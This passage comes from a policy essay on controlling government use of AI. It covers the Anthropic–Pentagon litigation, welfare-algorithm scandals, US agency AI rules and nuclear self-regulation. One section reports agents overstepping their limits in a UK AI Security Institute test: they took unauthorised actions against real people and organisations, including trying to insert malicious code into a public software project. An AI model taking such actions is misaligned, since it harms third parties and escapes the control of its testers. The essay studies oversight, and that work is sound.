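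The appeals court took the risk from future versions much more seriously. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but read the 2018 law as covering manipulation regardless of motive.

It is hard to see which AI supplier would be safe on this reasoning, because every developer shapes its models through training. Anthropic stood out because it openly refused two uses. Judge Henderson similarly warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage but not the honest enforcement of contract terms. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision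 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the law. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower statute. But Lin concluded that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment, while the appeals court concluded that it did.

Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for the two purposes, or required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded the powers of the office. She based the speech ruling on what Anthropic had *said* about its limits. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, and others had argued that the First Amendment also protects a developer's design choices, including a model's safeguards. If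 a higher court agreed, the government would find it much harder to compel a company to remove safeguards, though it could still buy from another supplier.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The California ruling may not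 be final either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### How NSPM-11 answers suppliers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way. One of its two provisions limiting suppliers requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a supplier can still make changes with the government's prior approval.

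This provision would have changed little for Claude Gov, because Anthropic already could not alter it after deployment. It matters more for models that a company runs on its own servers. The military has a good reason to want it, because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. But it could also delay repairs. If a company discovered that its model confused people whose names have several spellings, it could correct the fault for an insurer at once, but an army could keep using the faulty version until the army approved the change.

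The second provision requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can do so for default, when the supplier has failed to do what it promised, or for convenience, which requires no fault. One refusal might not be a pattern, but a company that insisted on the same two limits in every negotiation could well qualify, even if it never broke a contract.

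Civilian purchasing rules treat safeguards differently. Under the General Services Administration's clause, a seller must tell the government if a change materially weakens a model's guardrails. A law professor who worked at the Federal Trade Commission argued in Fortune (2026) that government buyers would normally insist on safeguards, much as regulators require seatbelts and airbags. The Pentagon could have written Anthropic's two limits into its own specifications, but it objected to a supplier imposing them.

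### Whether a company should decide

Constitutional lawyers who study technology companies usually want the state to restrain those companies. Lucas Henrique Muniz da Conceição's essay *Private Power, Public Values* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that this assumes the state will protect people's rights. When a government threatens those rights, a company may be the one defending them. The essay compares Anthropic's refusal with Twitter's 2021 refusal of some Indian government requests to suspend accounts and remove posts about protests.

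Muniz da Conceição does not conclude that companies deserve the public's trust. Big technology companies have generally sided with the second Trump administration, and a company that defends constitutional values now may later find it more profitable to drop them. The essay therefore calls for "structured accountability" for both companies and governments. Current law provides little accountability for the limits a supplier sets. Under the state action doctrine, Anthropic has no constitutional duty to the public to refuse anything. The Americans its surveillance limit would protect are not parties to the contract, so they would probably have no claim against the company if it gave up the limit.

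David Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but argues that the company should not have been the one to set them. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) calls the practice "reverse regulation" because private firms dictate how public institutions may use a technology. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same objection in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, writing that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

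This objection is stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the limit on killing without human supervision. Anthropic knows better than most how often Claude makes mistakes, and a manufacturer that warns against using its product to kill people unsupervised is not really making public policy. The company's view that surveillance law is out of date is a political judgement, on which its executives have no more authority than other citizens. But it also had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

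When a supplier allows "all lawful uses" of its model, elected legislators decide part of what that permits in surveillance, which Congress regulates by statute. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that agrees to every lawful use in weapons is agreeing largely to whatever the department decides to allow.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses. Limits that both sides agree on before deployment would create much less uncertainty than case-by-case decisions by the supplier. Anthropic's two limits were agreed before deployment, but the exceptions it reportedly offered to grant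 by telephone were closer to case-by-case decisions.

Critics also say that refusing is pointless because a rival will supply whatever one company won't. OpenAI's announcement a day after the designation supports them. But this argument weakens the complaint about democracy. If the Pentagon can easily buy elsewhere, Anthropic has decided only what it will sell. A company has something like a veto only if its model is much better than the alternatives, and that advantage may not last. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to ban it, which suggests that the Pentagon valued something it couldn't immediately get from others.

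Nobody has shown publicly that Anthropic's limits worked, though defenders of supplier limits can argue that no other limits work without a statute. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Gantt doubts that a federal court would order a president to stop using AI in a military operation because of a breach of contract. The limits might still have influenced officials who wanted to honour the agreement, or lawyers who reviewed their plans, but those effects are hard to see from outside.

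Supplier limits can also disappear without any public decision. A contract term ends with the contract, and a new chief executive could drop it. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test powerful models before release, and Gantt reports that most had quietly retreated by 2025. Anthropic has also weakened its safety policy, though it kept these two limits when it expected the government's actions to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

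Gantt worries that private limits reduce the pressure for public ones. After the Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Gantt argues that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, there would have been no comparable exposure and less demand for a law. This is plausible, since the same limits had attracted little attention while the Pentagon accepted them. But the public learned about the disagreement because Anthropic refused to agree to every lawful use, and if it had quietly agreed, there would have been even less to expose.

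A legislature could keep the useful part of the arrangement by writing limits into procurement law. Every supplier would have to build the same safeguards or sign the same terms, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers. Voters could also hold legislators responsible for the limits. Legislators would need to know what suppliers have seen to write such a law well. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged. The order may make it harder for suppliers to explain to Congress their concerns about how agencies use their models.

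## Whether existing checks already control government AI

A government agency that uses AI badly already answers to courts, legislators, auditors and, in most countries, a constitution. If these checks work, a law extending AI safety duties to the state would mostly add paperwork. Most evidence on how well they work comes from welfare agencies, where automated decisions have harmed very large numbers of people and official inquiries later reconstructed what happened.

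### Four welfare systems and what stopped them

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. People on benefits had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with their reports as a possible overpayment. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then honestly claimed benefits for the other six, would seem to have earned A$1,000 each fortnight while on benefits. That person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

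Several checks failed to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme before a court case did. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that calculating debts by averaging income was probably unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 without settling whether the scheme was legal, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but it continued. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged debts had no legal basis, but the government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, few other people could use them. The scheme collapsed only when Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid office, challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded.

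In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded that they repay a full year's benefits. A risk model helped choose whom to investigate, and it counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long. Journalists, a parents' lawyer and two persistent members of parliament did more than the courts to expose the affair. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

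The Dutch government also ran SyRI, a system that combined up to 17 categories of personal data to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges could not check how the risk model worked because the government had refused to disclose it, and they counted that refusal against the government.

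Michigan's MiDAS computer system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud for almost two years. An early review found an error rate of 93%. A fuller state review in 2017 found that 85% of the roughly 40,200 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which a person had taken some part.

| System | People harmed | How long it ran | What stopped it |
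|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Over four years | A test case in the Federal Court |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 30,000 parents | More than a decade | Journalists and legislators, then a change of course by the courts |
| SyRI | No documented wrongful penalties | About five years | A court applying human rights law |
| MiDAS | Around 40,000 | Nearly two years | Mainly pressure from a federal lawsuit |

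Defenders of the existing checks can point out that all of these systems ended without an AI statute. SyRI is their best example, because Dutch law let organisations sue in the public interest before anyone had proved an injury. In the other three cases, the checks provided a remedy only after people had been harmed. Robodebt continued for years after government lawyers first doubted it.

All four systems were simple compared with a frontier model. Anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic by hand, and MiDAS mostly matched records against fixed rules. These cases are poor evidence of how a frontier model might fail, but better evidence of how long an agency can ignore warnings and which outsiders can make it act on them.

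Robodebt and MiDAS may make existing checks look more effective than they would be for frontier AI. The victims of both schemes faced demands for money, so they could eventually find out that something was wrong. Robodebt also made the same mistake in every case, so a single test case could undo the whole scheme. A language model that assessed claims might make a different mistake for each claimant, and a ruling for one would then do little to help the others. However, the model could give each claimant written reasons to challenge, which would help if those reasons reflected how it had reached the decision.

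A remedy that takes four years is not much use for the most dangerous failures, such as a theft of model weights. Even under Europe's duty to protect, a court would usually hear the case only after the harm had occurred.

### The rules for American civilian agencies

Agencies can also check themselves in advance. The main American rules for this are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It concentrates on *high-impact* AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, among other things. An agency must do the following for each high-impact use:

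- test the system before deploying it
- write an impact assessment, which somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- monitor it for harm
- train its operators
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. A limited pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must tell OMB of a waiver within 30 days and publish a summary. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so nobody can sue to enforce it.

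On paper, these duties resemble what the EU will require of public bodies from December 2027, and they started earlier. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to detect benefit fraud, screen job applicants or identify criminal suspects. But its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because dividing annual income by 26 is such a rule.

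The memorandum is also a poor substitute for the duties in frontier AI laws. It does not specifically require tests for weapons knowledge or for a model's ability to escape control. It also exempts most research, so it might not cover a model that a national laboratory trained purely for science. While frontier AI laws aim to protect model weights, the memorandum requires agencies to share custom-developed models and their weights across the government, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and public safety.

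### How agencies met the deadline

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 AI uses in 56 agencies' 2025 inventories. Agencies labelled 445 of them (about one in eight) high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April what they had done. Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had retired or pulled back four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted updates.

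Waivers were rare. The only one FedScoop describes is for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Energy Department had not even classified as high-impact. Agencies could avoid the requirements more easily by reclassifying a tool. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which may well have been correct, since an office assistant does not usually decide anyone's rights.

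Homeland Security's changes are harder to defend. The department updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes the revisions. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had listed for the tool. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also deleted its safeguard entries for a licence plate reader, and moved the reader back to "pilot" although it had been running since September 2025. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for about a year before the inventory showed it as deployed.

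The same update contains the best evidence that the rules do some good. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The deadline may have prompted this, though a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that ICE dropped the tool because it was not very useful.

Much therefore depends on who decides which uses are high-impact. In August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and adopts the result. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can heavily influence a decision without formally making it. Under the memorandum itself, a use can be high-impact even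 with human oversight.

The personnel office also assumes that agencies have people to do the reviewing. In October an Agriculture Department official said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Michigan's figures suggest that human involvement helps a good deal, but even with it the error rate was 44%, which is still terrible.

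### What auditors can find, and what they can't

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, sometimes catch these problems. The Small Business Administration had told the public that it had no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general reported that the agency had never convened its AI governance board and had left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the system could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. This check worked about as well as an advisory one can, but it came nearly six months after the deadline.

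GAO covers the whole executive branch, but it depends on agencies' cooperation. In a 2026 audit, GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges experts had identified. The guidance fully addressed only two, according to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*, and OMB did not comment on the draft. Four agencies readily accepted GAO's advice to collect lessons from their AI purchases, but that request posed little threat to them. Agencies cooperated less with a more sensitive audit of how the cost-cutting team DOGE had handled government data. Four gave incomplete information and two did not engage at all, according to Bracken (2026) in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. That audit was not about AI, but an auditor examining an AI system would need the same access.

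Investigators also need records. The royal commission on Robodebt could show who had known what because it had the officials' emails and legal advice. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The output may become a record if an official relies on it in a decision or circulates it, but some of these records are "transitory", and agencies may destroy them when they no longer need them. This is sensible for a request to tidy up an email but riskier when an agent carries out a long task, because the discarded material may be the only evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

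### Secret systems and the double black box

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. NSM-25 required similar safeguards for many of them until President Trump rescinded it, so the usual overseers of secret programmes are now responsible for much of the control over secret uses. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes these overseers' work much harder.

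The outer box in Deeks's title is classification, which hides what an agency does from the public and from most of the government. The inner box is the model, whose workings even its users may not understand. Suppose an intelligence agency's model ranks a man as a threat because it has confused two spellings of his name. The man does not know this. A member of Congress may know that the programme exists but probably does not know that it ranked this man. The analyst can see the man's rank but not the reason for it. An agency lawyer with every necessary clearance could confirm that the analyst followed procedure and still miss the mistake.

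Courts rarely hear such cases. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. American judges often have to dismiss a case because of government secrecy, though the SyRI judges treated it as a reason to rule against the state.

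Congress has more power than the courts here, but members of the minority generally cannot issue a subpoena on their own. In October 2026, for example, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on AI in military operations, including what records the government keeps and what its contracts say (Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

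One reply to Deeks is that overseers with security clearances have found violations in secret programs before. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a surveillance database in an opinion that the government released in 2023. The oversight system caught these searches, although the public learned of them late. Reviewers could check whether each search had a proper purpose because people had typed the searches and the database had logged them. But reviewers may be unable to find out why an AI model ranked one name above another.

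Another reply is that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can see where an analyst's hunch came from. A model is in some ways easier to check, because an inspector can run it thousands of times on invented cases, changing only the spelling of a name, and find the fault without understanding the model's internals. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the claim that opacity defeats oversight. But such testing works only if the inspector has access to the model, realistic test data and the skill to use them. Deeks herself doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest uses somewhat as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's written approval and notice to the intelligence committees.

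### An incident at a government institute

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the kind of AI incident that safety laws for companies are supposed to address. It was testing how well several companies' models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, which was common practice for such tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to one Anthropic model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer there rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

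AISI had very few AI-specific duties. The UK has no statute on frontier AI safety, and *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps. General law still applied, so a serious leak of personal data, for example, would have triggered a duty to notify the data protection regulator. Copying the American frontier laws would not have helped, because AISI had not trained the models it was testing.

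AISI reported the incident anyway. It ended the runs within an hour of its security alert, told the platform that hosted the project, contacted others affected and published its findings. It planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It also acknowledged that its staff had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that they had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unauthorised activity had begun three days before anyone noticed.

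In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on September 7 that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. The minister announced money and guidance, including part of a £115 million package for responding to incidents with AI agents, and promised to consider stronger protections in a forthcoming statutory code.

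Parliament's scrutiny was slower. On the day of the minister's statement, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute appeared before the committee on October 13, on a panel with senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Ten days later, AISI (2026) published a further study of why the model had behaved as it did. The committee's November report recommends a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which on its face would still not cover a government tester.

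AISI arguably did most of what a reporting law would have required, without a law, which is some evidence that the existing checks work. But AISI is an unusually favourable case. Its purpose is to find and publish dangerous behaviour in AI, most of its value depends on its reputation for candour, and outsiders had already seen some of what the agents did. A military cyber unit that had the same accident on a secret network would have none of these reasons to disclose it. The incident also supports the argument that a model is as dangerous when a government runs it as when a company does, since much the same thing happened at two companies and a government institute in one summer.

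### Evidence that would settle the question

Auditors could test the labels in the American inventories at fairly low cost by independently classifying a random sample of the roughly 3,200 uses that agencies did not label high-impact. If the auditors agreed with nearly all the labels, Homeland Security's downgrades and the unlisted loan pilot would look like isolated lapses. If they disagreed with a large share, agencies could not be trusted to decide which of their own systems need safeguards.

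Researchers could also compare how long faults last in Europe and the United States, measured from the first internal warning to the correction. From December 2027, European welfare offices and police forces will have statutory duties for high-risk AI, while American agencies follow a memorandum that the White House can withdraw. Counting faults would be misleading, because an agency that looks harder will find more of them. Even a clear difference in correction times might have other causes, such as better-staffed regulators.

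Neither comparison would cover secret systems. For those, an auditor with security clearance could put a known fault, such as the confusion over spellings, into a test copy of a system and see whether the agency's lawyers and inspectors find it. If they usually did, Deeks's argument would be much weaker. The legislature could publish how often they found the faults without revealing anything about the system.

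So far, too few incidents involving frontier models in government hands are known for a count to be useful. AISI says it is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. Finding earlier incidents would be strong evidence that a capable and well-meaning public body can miss such behaviour for months. A clean result would be more convincing if METR or another outside organisation had checked it.

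## Whether a state can be made to obey its own safety laws

Britain's AI Security Institute reported its own accident though no law required it to. A law for public bodies also has to work on agencies that would rather keep quiet, and sceptics doubt that any law can. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal made the classic case in a 1977 essay on whether the government can regulate itself. A regulator can threaten to put a firm out of business, but a public agency has allies in the legislature who can get it exempted. They concluded that "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro 2016, *When Governments Regulate Governments*). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, soon provided an example. Its Tellico Dam threatened an endangered fish, and after the authority lost in court, Congress exempted the dam.

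Konisky and Teodoro also argue that safety rules are harder for a town to obey than for a private utility. A private utility that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers, but a town's managers have to win political support for the money. Punishing a town is also harder for the regulator, because the fine falls on the public that the regulator serves. They therefore predict that public bodies will break safety rules more often than firms and face less punishment from regulators.

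Governments have run dangerous reactors, chemical plants and workplaces for decades, under rules of varying strictness, so there is a fair amount of evidence on whether the sceptics are right.

### Reactors and bomb factories

Until the mid-1970s a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated private reactors. A 1974 law broke it up. An independent licensing body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the regulation of civil reactors. The weapons sites went to what became the Energy Department, which continued to write and enforce most of its own nuclear safety rules. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) reports that the law still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of those sites.

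In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. At the time, no outside safety regulator could have shut down a weapons plant.

The weapons sites left extensive contamination. At Hanford, in Washington State, 177 underground tanks hold roughly 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and dozens have probably leaked. Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, released uranium dust over its neighbours and polluted some of their wells. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, in 1989, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department now estimates that its remaining clean-up will cost more than $500 billion.

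The NRC deserves only part of the credit for the difference. Weapons plants dissolved spent fuel to extract plutonium, which creates far more liquid waste than running a reactor does, and much of the dumping took place before the NRC existed. The NRC also makes mistakes. It let the owner of Davis-Besse, a civil reactor in Ohio, postpone an inspection, and in 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. But self-regulation did harm of its own. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites a Library of Congress report that found the urgency of the arms race had put production ahead of safety.

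An outside regulator might have been able to oversee the weapons sites too. An advisory committee recommended one in 1995, and the NRC and the Energy Department then tried the idea at three sites. The NRC concluded that it could regulate such sites without much difficulty, but none of the three made weapons, so the trial didn't show that an outsider could regulate a weapons plant. The department ended the experiment in 1999, which showed that it could decline to be regulated.

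### An inspector that can only advise

Congress had chosen a weaker remedy in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board has a staff of about 110 and oversees about 100 facilities at ten Energy Department sites. According to GAO, the Board cannot make rules or impose penalties. It publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing, and reports unresolved problems to Congress every year. It also keeps resident inspectors and other technical staff at five of the sites and posts the inspectors' weekly reports on its website.

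Under this arrangement, the Board has found hazards. In January 2024 it reported that Los Alamos moved radioactive material by road without analysing certain possible accidents, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. At a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, the designers assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before receiving any radiation. The Board asked the department to explain.

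Advice can be enough to stop work. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused most operations in its plutonium building, weeks after the Board's staff had found weaknesses in the precautions against an accidental chain reaction. But the decision was the director's, and a less cautious director could have carried on.

The Board depends on access, which the department has restricted more than once. A 2018 departmental order narrowed what the Board could see. Congress responded by giving the Board a statutory right to "prompt and unfettered access", and the two agencies later signed an agreement on how it would work. But in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, Neugeboren (2026) reports that the Board's chair told Congress over the summer that the Board had been refused unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, and operational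 databases. In September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators called the obstruction and looser federal safety rules an "urgent threat", according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

A president can also disable the Board by failing to nominate members. It has not had all five members since 2017. It lost its quorum of three for nine months under President Biden and again in January 2025, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that it had one member by that October. Without a quorum, it can't hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that the secretary must answer. Exchange Monitor notes that the inspectors kept working and that the departing chairman delegated to senior staff the power to demand reports from the department. That was sensible, though Congress could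 have provided for it in the statute.

Presidents can also put pressure on licensing bodies. The NRC is revising 47 regulations under an executive order, and its proposals would drop the rule that radiation doses must be as low as reasonably achievable. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questions whether the NRC has considered the combined effect on safety. The senators could read the proposals in advance because the NRC has to publish a proposed rule before adopting it. The Energy Department can change many of its internal safety orders without publishing a proposal first.

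### Letting states fine federal sites

States cannot regulate federal sites unless Congress consents, which it has done in stages in environmental law. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to meet state requirements on air pollution like anyone else. Kentucky took this to mean that army bases and federal power plants needed state permits. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). It held that the sites had to meet the state's emission limits, but that Congress had not clearly required them to get permits, which were Kentucky's main way of checking compliance with those limits. Congress amended the act the following year to make federal facilities follow state permit rules too.

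Ohio sued the Energy Department over pollution at Fernald, and in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) the Court held that the state could not fine the department for past violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws. The state could seek fines only to enforce a court order, so a federal plant that polluted faced no such fines until a judge ordered it to stop. Less than six months later, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste law. Congress did not change the Clean Water Act, so federal sites are still protected from state fines for past violations of that law.

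The 1992 act answers several of the sceptics' objections. Even if a fine only moves public money around, the act generally requires states to spend it on environmental protection. The act also lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue orders to other federal agencies, after giving their heads a chance to discuss them. Federal employees do not pay the civil fines, but they can face criminal charges. In 1989, before the act passed, a jury found three civilians who managed chemical weapons work at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground guilty of hazardous waste crimes. They received probation and community service.

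New Mexico has used these powers against nuclear sites. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository near Carlsbad because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository stopped accepting waste for about three years. The state proposed penalties of about $54 million, and the Energy Department eventually agreed to spend about $74 million in New Mexico, largely on roads and water systems. The department also cut the 2014 fee for the consortium running Los Alamos by about 90%. That cut may well have hurt more than the settlement, because it reduced the profit of the consortium's owners, while the department paid for the settlement with taxpayers' money.

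### Exemptions that a president must sign

Hazardous waste law lets the president exempt a federal site, but only in the "paramount interest of the United States" and for no more than a year at a time. The president must report each exemption and its reason to Congress. Lack of money is not an acceptable reason unless the president asked Congress for the money and Congress refused.

The best-known exemption concerns the secret air base at Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51. In 1994 former workers and a widow sued, alleging that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits and made people ill. President Clinton signed the exemption in September 1995. It freed the base only from disclosing classified information, so the rules on handling waste still applied. Federal environmental inspectors had already visited the base. The workers' suit failed in 1998 because the government invoked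 state secrets.

This exemption is about as narrow as one for a secret site can be, and it requires the president to sign a decision that an agency would otherwise make quietly. Yet later presidents have routinely renewed it, and the public cannot judge whether the base needs it. The yearly signature helps only if someone in Congress is willing to ask about it.

### What studies of compliance found

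Konisky and Teodoro tested their predictions on more than 4,000 power plants and hospitals, using clean-air records from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 larger water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They compared public and private facilities of the same kind, adjusting for factors such as size and local poverty.

| | Public compared with private facilities |
|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | About 9% more likely |
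| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | About 20% more likely |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| Receiving a fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely |

The percentages are relative to mostly low averages, and the two clean-air gaps are only about one percentage point each. When the researchers included every type of facility in the clean-air data, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They also found signs that regulators took formal action against public water utilities less often, but that difference could easily be chance.

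The sceptics are right that public bodies tend to comply somewhat less, but enforcement can still work against them. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, studied about 2,500 large facilities in six states under the Clean Water Act from 1997 to 2016. It found that enforcement against a government facility reduced its later violations, while enforcement against private ones had no significant effect. Municipal sewage works exceeded pollution limits more often than private plants, but were much more diligent about reporting their violations.

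That last finding is encouraging for AI incident reporting, because a sewage manager who exceeds a limit has little to gain personally by hiding it, though a general might have more. Most of the public facilities in both studies belong to towns, which answer to a state or federal regulator and do no classified work. Neither study tests the 1992 act or measures how a weapons laboratory would respond to a fine. The safest conclusion is that ordinary public bodies respond to enforcement when a higher level of government is willing to carry it out.

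### Workplaces, deaths and personal data

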